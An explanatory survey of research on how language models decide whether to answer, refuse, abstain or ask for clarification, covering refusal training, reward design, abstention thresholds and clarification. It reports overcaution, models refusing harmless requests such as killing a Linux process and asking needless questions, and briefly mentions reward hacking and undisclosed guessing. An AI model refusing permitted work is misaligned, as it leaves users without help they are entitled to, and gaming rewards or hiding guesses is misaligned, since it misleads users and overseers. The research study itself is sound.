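|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 added to the end token's score | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| End token retrained | 4.3 | 33.0 |

The best choice depends on how bad each error is. The researchers combine them as

cost = invented words per minute + κ × lost words per minute

where κ is how many invented words are as bad as one lost word. Setting the costs of the first two versions equal gives κ = (32.5 − 10.1) / (17.6 − 1.6) = 1.4. If losing a real word is more than about 1.4 times as bad as inventing one, the unmodified model is the better of the two, in spite of all the invented text. The lost words also fall unevenly. The retrained version returned nothing for 8% of clean speech clips, but for 39% of clips with accented speech and 43% of those with heavy background noise.

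A separate detector avoids much of this trade-off. On the clips the researchers had used during development, a program that detects voices cut the share of non-speech clips with invented words to 1.3% while blocking no more than 10% of the real speech. Whisper's own no-speech token, scored separately before transcription starts, cut the share to 4.3%. Whisper could therefore already distinguish silence from speech, but its end token made poor use of that information.

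Translation models have a similar problem. Given an empty line, punctuation or random characters, NLLB wrote words 27.5% of the time. This contrasts with the earlier finding that a translation model's most probable output for a real sentence is often empty.

Silence is only partly comparable to an incomplete chat prompt. "Can you remind me to call" contains most of a message, and a voice detector can't identify that the name is missing.

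### Is a good guess better than a question?

A serious objection to counting answers as failures is that an assistant may serve the user better by stating the likely reading and answering than by asking a clarifying question. Many incomplete prompts have an obvious reading, and clarifying questions take the user's time.

A simple calculation shows when this is right. Let *q* be the chance that the best guess is correct, *L* the cost to the user of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of a clarifying question. If the user's reply would settle the matter, asking is better when

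(1 − *q*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose the guess about Annie has a 60% chance of being right, and correcting a wrong guess or answering a question takes 10 seconds. Guessing loses an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 seconds, less than the 10 seconds for a question, so the assistant should guess. If the same guess starts a research report that takes 20 minutes to run and read, guessing loses an average of 8 minutes, so the assistant should ask.

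Several of the experiments support guessing when a wrong guess would do little harm. Removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema with methotrexate did not hurt one of Wen and colleagues' agents, since its report covered severe cases anyway. Replacing "sodium hydroxide" and "zeolite" with "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" in a chemistry question even raised the score. In Kamiński and colleagues' conversations, those with an early answer ended correctly about as often as those without, because the models revised their answers as more requirements arrived. The random questions in their test show that asking at a bad time can do a lot of harm.

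But the simulated users there supplied every requirement regardless of how the model replied. A real user who receives a program that looks complete may stop reading and use it. Asking questions until the user had nothing to add also worked better than answering unaided for all four models, although it requires a program that can detect when the user has finished.

Wrong guesses about what a user means can lower models' scores on real questions. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean online forums, such as "How do I remove this?" next to a photo of a ceiling fitting. They rewrote each question to spell out what the user had left implicit. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's from 21.2% to 43.0%. Letting GPT-5 search the web with the original question helped less than rewriting the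 question.

An assistant that asks the user for clarification wouldn't get all of this gain. The rewritten questions name things visible in the picture, such as the video game in a screenshot, and a user who needed help may not have known the name. The researchers also discarded questions that strong models found easy, so we can learn little from the results about the many vague questions that models already handle well.

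Wen and colleagues found that in three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Agents probably stated an assumption when the question was especially vague and any guess was likely to be wrong, so the finding doesn't show that stating one makes a report worse. Stating the assumption should still lower *L*, because the user can spot a wrong guess at once. But the finding suggests that an agent that notices a question is this vague should often ask before it starts.

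Models also disclose their guesses less often than the objection implies. In most of these tests, they usually guessed without saying so. If a user asks who played Annie, "Aileen Quinn played Annie in the 1982 film" shows which film the assistant chose and takes hardly longer to read than "Aileen Quinn played Annie". With the shorter answer, a user who meant the 2014 film may never find out that it was wrong.

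## How does refusal training teach a model to decline?

Developers teach a model to write refusals the same way they teach it to write recipes, by making certain text more probable after certain messages. For example, one instruction-tuning dataset pairs an instruction to write a guide to breaking into a house with a response that begins "I'm sorry" and offers help with something legal instead.

Refusal training therefore relies on a model's habit of answering and gives it no practice at staying silent. The training also gives little practice at noticing missing information, because the request about the house is complete and clear.

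### Learning from example refusals

The simplest method is to add refusals to the instruction-tuning data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues started with 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies. They had GPT-3.5 turn the questions into instructions and write safe responses, most of them refusals, which they reviewed by hand. They mixed 100 to 2,000 of these pairs with 20,000 ordinary ones and trained three small base models on the result.

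When trained without safety examples, LLaMA-7B responded unsafely to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked. Adding 100 safety examples made its responses less harmful, as scored by a second model trained on human ratings, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful. Its scores on tests of general ability hardly changed.

The wording of the examples affected what the model learned. When Bianchi and colleagues trained a model on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?"), it obeyed harmful instructions more often than when they trained it on the same questions rewritten as instructions. Even models trained without safety examples gave safe replies when asked whether they agreed with a hateful claim, but they could still write an argument for the claim when instructed to. With ambiguous questions, too, models' replies can differ from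 their judgments.

### Refusing harmless requests

Too many example refusals make a model turn down requests it should answer, which is called over-refusal. XSTest, introduced by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2023, measures this with safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues used 50 prompts from an early version, including words with two meanings, figures of speech ("kill time") and harmless targets ("kill weeds"). A model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of these prompts with exaggerated caution.

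When a model refuses harmless requests, it has probably learned to associate certain words with refusing. Suppose "kill" appears in 60 training requests that get a refusal and three that get an answer. A model that refused whenever it saw the word would be right about 95% of the time on that data, so training would do little to make it use the rest of the request. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of an assistant that declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". A Linux process is a running program, and "killing" one means stopping it. The book argues that the training method is not to blame for such failures and that the accepted remedy is to change the training data.

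The full XSTest has 250 safe prompts. It also includes unsafe ones, because otherwise a model that never refused would get a perfect score. In 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues released OR-Bench, which used language models to generate about 80,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference training can also make a model too cautious. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes models that recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. For harmful requests, the researchers had crowdworkers compare two replies and pick the more harmful one. If a plain refusal is the least harmful reply, a model can learn it easily and then has little room to improve. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that tested helpfulness.

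*Constitutional AI* (2022) trained a model to be harmless using comparisons made by a language model that followed written principles. It reports that earlier models trained on human preferences often gave canned responses such as "I can't answer that", whereas the new model was virtually never evasive and often gave nuanced replies to provocative prompts. The researchers told the crowdworkers who compared the models to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were about equally harmless.

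### Rewards based on written rules

General principles leave a lot to the judgment of whoever compares the replies. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes problems OpenAI had when it relied on human ratings. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other countries. The first model trained on the human safety data got a perfect safety score, but it also refused every harmless request in the test set. The comparisons had included too few cases where refusing a harmless request ranked below answering it.

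Mu and colleagues replaced the human safety ratings with rules. Their policy assigns each request one of three kinds of response:

- a short apology and refusal, for most prohibited requests;
- a gentler refusal that acknowledges the user's feelings, for requests about self-harm;
- an ordinary answer.

A language model then judges whether statements about the reply are true, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". The total reward for a reply is

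R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is usually the judge's estimated probability that one of the statements is true, and each *w* is that statement's weight. The researchers set the weights so that an ideal reply would score above a flawed one.

Suppose R_helpful is 2 for complying with a harmful request and 0.5 for refusing it. If complying has a weight of −3 and refusing a weight of +1.5, and the judge is certain about both replies, complying scores 2 − 3 = −1 and refusing scores 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The rules for harmless requests reward complying instead.

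The method used 6,700 prompts, each with four machine-written replies. The researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand, which they used to tune the judge. For comparison, they trained another model on human ratings of replies to the same prompts. Members of the team then judged replies to 283 harmless requests and 70 that should be refused, without seeing which model had written each reply.

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
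|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings added | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with rules refused 3% of the harmless requests, compared with about 15% for the one trained on human ratings, but it was slightly less safe. On 790 WildChat messages that a moderation program had flagged as unsafe, 96.0% of its replies were free of unsafe content, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on human ratings. These percentages don't show how bad the unsafe replies were, which determines whether fewer refusals are worth the loss in safety.

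The gap in over-refusal was much smaller on the 198 XSTest prompts that fell within OpenAI's policy. The model trained on human ratings refused 4.5% of them, and the one trained with rules refused 0.5%. These prompts were among the 283 harmless requests, so most refusals in that larger set probably came from the other requests, which were real chat messages that the moderation program had flagged. A model can do well on prompts like "How can I kill a Python process?" and still be too cautious with harmless requests that are closer to what the policy prohibits.

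### From refusals to safe completions

In 2025, OpenAI changed what it rewards in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the earlier approach using two requests to o3, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. Both asked for the electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 provided the figures when the request read like an engineering specification, but refused when it asked how to light the material. The information would have been equally dangerous in both cases, but o3 had learned to judge the user's intent from the wording.

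The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the reply instead. In the first stage, a model reads the relevant safety policy, reasons about the request and writes one of three kinds of reply: a full answer, general information without the dangerous details, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the new model on the request, reasoning and reply, so it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

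In the second stage, the model gets a reward for each reply:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Here *h* is how helpful the reply is and *s* is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering something else of use. Some invented scores for the pyrotechnics request show the effect:

| Reply | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the electrical details | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
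| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Safety standards and how to get the manufacturer's data | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An empty response would be perfectly safe but would receive no reward. A bare refusal receives little more, so the model learns to include something useful when it declines. GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics request began with an apology, then pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. A program that counts apologies would classify this reply as a refusal, though a user with a fireworks licence might find it fairly helpful.

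Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. A reasoning model judged both versions' replies to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained on safe completions was safer when a request could serve either good or bad purposes, and about as safe as the other version on the remaining requests. Its safe replies to malicious requests also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

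Some of that last gain follows from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a reply with suitable alternatives 3, and so rewards what the model had learned to do. The judgments of outside reviewers are better evidence because those reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy. Three to five of them compared each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour.

| Models compared | Replies rated safe | More helpful reply |
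|---|---|---|
| Same model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Same model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides safety training, so the first two rows are a fairer test of the method.

GPT-5's unsafe replies tended to be less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The prompts included harmless ones that looked risky, to check for over-refusal. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point without making the model less safe. That suggests fewer needless refusals, but a helpfulness score isn't a refusal rate, so it can't be compared directly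 with the XSTest figures.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method changes what the model writes when it refuses, but not which requests it refuses.

### Seeing a refusal coming

Software can often predict a refusal before the model writes anything, using the probabilities of every possible first token. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, recorded these probabilities for about 3,000 chats that ended in a harmful request, a thank-you, a greeting or an ordinary message. A simple classifier then sorted each chat based on the three others with the most similar probabilities.

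The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of predicted refusals that were right with the share of actual refusals found. The scores for refusals ranged from 0.987 to 0.999, where 1 is perfect.

The classifier behind these scores may be detecting harmful requests, which models usually but not always refuse, rather than refusals themselves. The researchers labelled chats as refusals because they ended in a harmful request, apparently without checking what each model wrote next. With the two reasoning models, they also inserted an empty set of working notes before reading the probabilities, so the result doesn't show that anyone could predict a refusal before such a model has done its reasoning.

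The classifier labeled some ordinary chats as refusals, and most of these were incomplete prompts. For instance, the small models received "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below it. According to Kainan and Zychlinski, models tend to reply that they can't help without the missing text. Models usually answer incomplete prompts, for example by naming one of several actresses who played Annie. The translation prompt is an exception, perhaps because there is no obvious guess to make about the missing sentence.

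Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, made this early signal something a developer can adjust. They added a special token to the start of every response in the training data, one for refusals and another for ordinary answers. The trained model therefore begins each reply by predicting which kind it will be. The software picks the refusal token whenever

p(refusal token | *x*) > *T*

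where *x* is the conversation and *T* is a threshold that the developer sets. If the refusal token has a probability of 0.3, the model declines with a threshold of 0.2 and answers with a threshold of 0.5. In the paper's example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the model points out that H. G. Wells wrote it. With a high one, it replies that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

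The researchers trained Llama-3 8B on ordinary chats and about 10,000 examples of declining. Many of these examples were abstentions, where the request was incomplete or the model couldn't answer the question, and others were refusals of unsafe requests. On a test with 1,000 requests to decline and 379 to answer, raising the threshold for declining reduced both correct and mistaken refusals without retraining. Adding about 1,000 harmless requests that resembled the ones to decline improved the balance between correct and mistaken refusals.

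### A model that declines by default

The evidence so far suggests that models answer unless training gives them a reason to decline. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found something closer to the opposite in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The study looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they affect one another.

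When the prompt was plain text to complete, with no chat formatting, the model guessed that Michael Batkin plays pickleball. When a user asked which sport he plays, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a record of a sports figure by that name.

The tracing suggested that features active in almost any chat with a user switch on a group of "can't answer" features, which lead to an apology. It also suggested that an unfamiliar name strengthens the "can't answer" features, and that a familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress them, so the model answers "basketball".

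Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the "unknown name" features didn't stop it from answering about Jordan, and the other changes had to be large to have much effect. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

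Whether answering is the default depends on whether "default" refers to the model's internal mechanism or to the behavior users usually see. In this model, answering a factual question seems to require suppressing the "can't answer" features. Most questions are about familiar things, so this suppression happens nearly all the time, and users mostly see answers. The tendency to decline also depends on the chat format, which suggests that the model acquired it after its first stage of training.

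Suppression can also happen when it shouldn't. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave one he didn't write. Its "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because it recognised his name. The same could happen with "Who played Annie?", which includes a title the model recognises but doesn't specify the production, though Lindsey and colleagues didn't test ambiguous questions.

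Models also have an identifiable internal representation for refusing harmful requests. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, this representation appears to build on what the model learned about particular dangers from its original training text. Later training seems to connect this knowledge to more general features for harmful requests, which lead to a refusal. The experiments with response-only training suggest that some of that connection may already exist in base models.

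### Refusals that the model doesn't write

A safety classifier can also block a request, which gives Claude's response the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists refusals written by the model as standard text responses, so developers can tell the two apart.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if the classifier acts before the model has produced anything, the response has empty content and zero output tokens. A user might see a blank screen, but this differs from an empty turn because the model didn't end the turn itself. The classifier can also interrupt a reply partway through, in which case the developer should discard the unfinished text.

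The response can name the policy category that triggered the classifier, such as cyberattacks or biological harm. Another category covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply. A developer can trigger this category by accident by telling the model to fill in a "thinking" section before answering.

Classifiers over-refuse too. The documentation, which covers models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, warns that harmless security work can trigger the cyber category and beneficial life sciences research the biological one. Anthropic's billing rules roughly indicate where this happens most. As of September 2026, the company charges for refusals that arrive before any output only in categories where it has measured few false alarms, which include biological harm but not cyber harm.

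If a classifier mistakenly refuses a request, developers can have it sent automatically to another Claude model, and Anthropic says this usually gets a response. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its abilities, so a less capable model may answer a question that a stronger one was not allowed to.

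## How can a model be trained to say it cannot answer, or to ask first?

"I don't know" is harder to label as the right response than a refusal is, because it depends on what a particular model knows. Every model should refuse to help someone break into a house, so developers can label that request once and train any model on the label. A clarifying question is right only if the user left out something that matters. Training a model to give either response also has to overcome an incentive to guess, because most tests of language models reward guessing.

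### Why guessing wins on most tests

If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", guessing scores higher on average than declining, as with the training rewards discussed earlier. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, and admit that the proof is trivial. They also checked how ten influential benchmarks are scored and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades chat replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing made-up facts.

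Developers use accuracy scores to choose between versions of a model, so they may choose a version that guesses over one that declines when unsure. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. But o4-mini answers almost every question and more than three-quarters of its answers are wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declines and makes far fewer errors.

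Better text in the first stage of training wouldn't eliminate wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text has no errors and includes many people saying they don't know.

The argument shows what a model that maximised its test scores would do, but not why today's models guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for answering, but ran no experiment to separate their effects. Test scores can't be the whole explanation, since base models trained only on poems or recipes also began to answer general questions.

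### Putting a price on errors

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *q* is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering scores on average

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% confident would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should decline. At 80% confidence it would average +0.2 and should answer.

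Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version. They added a safeguard in which the model answers each SimpleQA question twice and declines if the answers disagree. The safeguard lowered Gemini's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, but when the instructions stated a 1-point penalty for errors, it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same pattern.

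All four models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but still far too rarely. Without the safeguard, at penalties of 3 or 9 points, each model would have scored higher by declining every question.

Smaller models hardly respond to the threshold, but they abstain far more often when the prompt explicitly offers that option. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than a percentage point, although a higher threshold should lead to more abstention.

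These models also lost many correct answers. When told never to abstain, they were right on 35% to 61% of the questions. A model that could get 35% right but answers only 9% is declining at least 26 questions in every 100 that it would have answered correctly. A high threshold requires giving up some lucky guesses, but a threshold of 0.5 should require giving up fewer of them than a threshold of 0.9.

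Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They still barely responded to the threshold, so better self-knowledge alone would not have fixed their behaviour.

Results for larger models vary. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, when given no threshold, tended to decline only if its confidence fell below about 39%. Stated thresholds did change its decisions, but its own confidence affected them only about two-thirds as much as it should have. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose, even when instructed to use their confidence to decide. Stating the rule in a test makes the scoring fair, but a model probably needs training under such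 rules before it follows them. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users seldom state a threshold.

### What a clarifying question is worth

Suppose "Who played Annie?" has a 70% chance of meaning the 1982 film and a 30% chance of meaning the 2014 one. Naming the right actress is worth 1 to the user, and naming the wrong one is worth 0. Under the earlier rule for when to ask, the model should ask which film the user means if the inconvenience of being asked is less than 0.3 on the same scale.

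Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a general formula for the value of asking a question *a*, given the conversation so far *h*:

V(*a* | *h*) = E[ max over *y* of E(U(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*) ] − max over *y* of E(U(*y*) | *h*)

Here *o* is the user's answer, *y* is the model's final reply and U(*y*) is its value to the user. E is an average over the information the model lacks. The first term is the value of the best reply given the user's answer, and the second is the value of the best reply without that answer. For Annie, the difference is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

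For "Can you remind me to call", the most likely contact might have a 5% chance of being right, so asking is worth 0.95. Asking is worth nothing for the question about Cleopatra's dream.

A test that ends after one reply can't measure any of this. It gives the guess about Annie an average score of 0.7 and the clarifying question 0. Penalizing errors doesn't necessarily help. At a threshold of 0.5, the guess averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is still higher than the 0 for a question scored as an abstention. At 0.75, the guess averages 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the question scores higher, but "I don't know" scores the same as the question. Kalai and colleagues leave ambiguity out of their theory for a related reason. Their definition of an error uses only the prompt and the reply, and neither specifies which film the user had in mind.

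Needless questions can outweigh the benefit of useful ones. Suppose 10 of 100 requests are as ambiguous as the one about Annie, and each question carries a penalty of 0.1. If a model asks about 8 of the 10 ambiguous requests and 27 of the 90 clear ones, the useful questions gain 8 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.6 and the needless ones lose 27 × 0.1 = 2.7. Users would be better off if this model never asked, even though it asks about most of the ambiguous requests and answers most of the clear ones without asking.

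### Training on labelled examples

The simplest way to teach a model to abstain is to find out what it doesn't know and train it to say so. Developers ask the model questions with known answers and compare its replies with those answers. In one version, they train it to give the correct answer to the questions it got right and to say "I don't know" to those it got wrong. R-Tuning, a well-known method from 2024, uses the same comparison but mainly trains the model to add whether it is sure of its answer.

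The training labels have to be based on what the model being trained can already answer. If it knows who wrote *Middlemarch*, training it to reply "I don't know" teaches it to withhold correct answers. Training it to give an answer it doesn't know risks teaching it to make up answers. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues cites a finding that training on facts new to a model can reduce made-up answers at first but increase them later.

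Labels of this kind don't cover incomplete requests. A model may know everything about both *Annie* films and still need to ask which one the user means. CoCoNot, a 2024 dataset, pairs incomplete requests, and several other kinds that a model shouldn't simply carry out, with suitable responses. It also includes similar-looking requests that the model should fulfil, which help prevent needless abstention. The refusal tokens described earlier let developers adjust how often a model declined, but the model still had to learn from examples which requests to decline.

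Labelled clarifying questions have a further weakness, because a question can look sensible without helping the model answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) addressed this by simulating several users who each interpret an ambiguous question differently. Each user answers a candidate clarifying question, the model replies, and training favours the clarifying question that best leads to the reply each user wanted. For example, "Do you mean the 1982 film or the 2014 one?" lets the model name the right actress for both simulated users. "Is this for a quiz?" helps neither, though someone judging only the model's first reply might like it just as much.

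### Rewarding a model for stopping

Reasoning models can spend a long time on an unanswerable question and still fail to abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* compares this with people's behaviour in an online study, where 83 participants judged whether maths and common-sense questions had a definite answer. They recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones.

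Reasoning models from six families abstained less reliably than the human participants. Their working notes were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, even though the models typically mentioned the missing information in the first quarter of the notes. When people answered an unanswerable question, they often supplied the missing detail from their own lives, for instance naming their own country's leader when asked who the prime minister was. Models more often made up a typical number and calculated with it.

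The researchers designed a reward to make models act on the gap once they had found it:

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5 × *a* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here *a* is 1 if the model was right to answer as it did or to abstain, and 0 otherwise. The notes contain *n* sentences, and sentence *k* is the first to mention that something is missing. Another model finds that sentence.

Suppose a model notices the gap when it writes sentence 10 of its notes, but writes 40 sentences in total before abstaining. The last three-quarters of its notes count as waste, so it scores 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences and abstains, it scores about 0.92. If it writes 40 sentences and then guesses, it scores 0.125.

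A model could also raise its reward by delaying the remark about the gap, which would make *k* larger. When the researchers checked for this, the notes had become shorter, and the remark came in about the same place or earlier.

They trained four small models with this reward and, for comparison, with two simpler rewards. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. The table shows averages across the four models.

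| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Reasoning on unanswerable questions | Reasoning on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | – | 1,261 tokens | 1,055 tokens |
| Correctness only | −2 points | 1,170 tokens | 1,068 tokens |
| Correctness, minus a penalty for length | −9 points | 243 tokens | 275 tokens |
| Correctness, minus reasoning after the gap is found | −3 points | 591 tokens | 689 tokens |

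All three rewards made the models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, by an average of roughly 15 to 18 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Rewarding correctness alone also worked, so the paper's title overstates the role of efficiency. In all three cases, the models trained on questions where abstaining counted as correct, which ordinary maths training lacks. The efficiency term cut reasoning by 44% without the large loss of accuracy that came with a plain length penalty.

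### Checking which question the model answered

Some errors come from answering a slightly different question. A model asked "Who played Annie?" may reason about the cast of the 1982 film and answer correctly for that film. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, turned this into a test for when a model should abstain:

1. The model reasons about the user's question.
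2. A model sees only that reasoning and reconstructs the question it seems to answer.
3. Software compares the reconstructed question with the original, and flags the reply for abstention if they differ.

For Annie, the reconstructed question might be "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?", and the added mention of the film would show that the model had picked one interpretation. A vote among three checks decides whether the questions match: a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, a language model's judgement, and a program that checks whether one text supports the other.

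Gourabathina and colleagues tested the method with four models on nine datasets. They counted a decision as correct if the model abstained when its answer would have been wrong, or answered when its answer would have been right. Their method beat all five alternatives in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 8.7% over the best alternative. With gpt-oss-120b, the largest model, it made the right decision 76% of the time, compared with 65% for the best alternative.

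About one decision in four is still wrong. The method should also have trouble when a model interprets a question correctly but produces a wrong answer, since its reasoning would still lead back to the same question. Even so, it did well on most of the datasets in which every question has an answer. The method adds steps to every reply and doesn't train the model, so without the check, the model would guess as before.

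### Learning which questions to ask

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3-8B, to ask useful questions when it can ask only a few. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, split each one into separate facts and hid 1 to 15 facts from each. A language model rewrote the remaining facts as an ordinary request for a picture. Qwen3-8B could then question a simulated user who knew the full description but revealed only what Qwen3-8B asked about. Finally, Qwen3-8B wrote a description for an image generator.

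The assistant's reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in this description. For each request, the researchers ran 32 conversations and trained the assistant to behave more as it had in those that scored above the average for that request. A detail that the assistant could guess from the request alone turned up in most of the 32, so it had little effect on which conversations scored above average. The training therefore mainly rewarded questions that uncovered details the assistant could not guess.

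When allowed one question per hidden detail, the trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the details, compared with 27.7% before training. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 13.6%, about the same as the untrained model's 14.8%, so the improvement came from better use of questions.

In one study, 76 participants wrote a request to reproduce a picture they could see, then answered questions for as long as they wanted.

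| Average per picture | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the full description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the image to the original | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The gains roughly doubled, but they are still small on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, but after statistical adjustment each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17. The number of questions alone therefore understates the effort the trained assistant required.

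The training taught the assistant which questions to ask far better than when to ask them. In the human study, neither version had to decide whether to ask, because the assistant always had another question and the participant chose when to stop. In the simulations, when the trained assistants could stop by themselves, they tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. Every training request was missing at least one detail, so the assistant got no practice at recognising a complete request.

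### When clarification confirms a misreading

Clarification is easy to score in programming, because tests can run the finished program. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tests an established way of deciding when to ask. The model writes up to ten programs for the same request, and software runs them on the same inputs. If the programs behave differently, the model asks a question based on the difference. A simulated user who knows which program is intended answers the question, and the process repeats. If the programs all behave the same, the model returns one of them without asking.

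The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini. MBPP, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench are sets of programming tasks, and other researchers had rewritten the requests to make them defective.

| Requests | Correct without asking | Correct with clarification | Correct on the original requests | Wrong at the start, and no question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 23.0% |
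| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% | 31.9% |

Clarification helped on every set. It nearly eliminated the gap on HumanEval, where the requests include examples of the right output, but much of the gap remained on MBPP. One reason, shown in the last column, is that on many tasks all ten programs made the same mistake, so nothing triggered a question.

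One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. Comparing repeated answers cannot reveal a misreading that the model makes every time.

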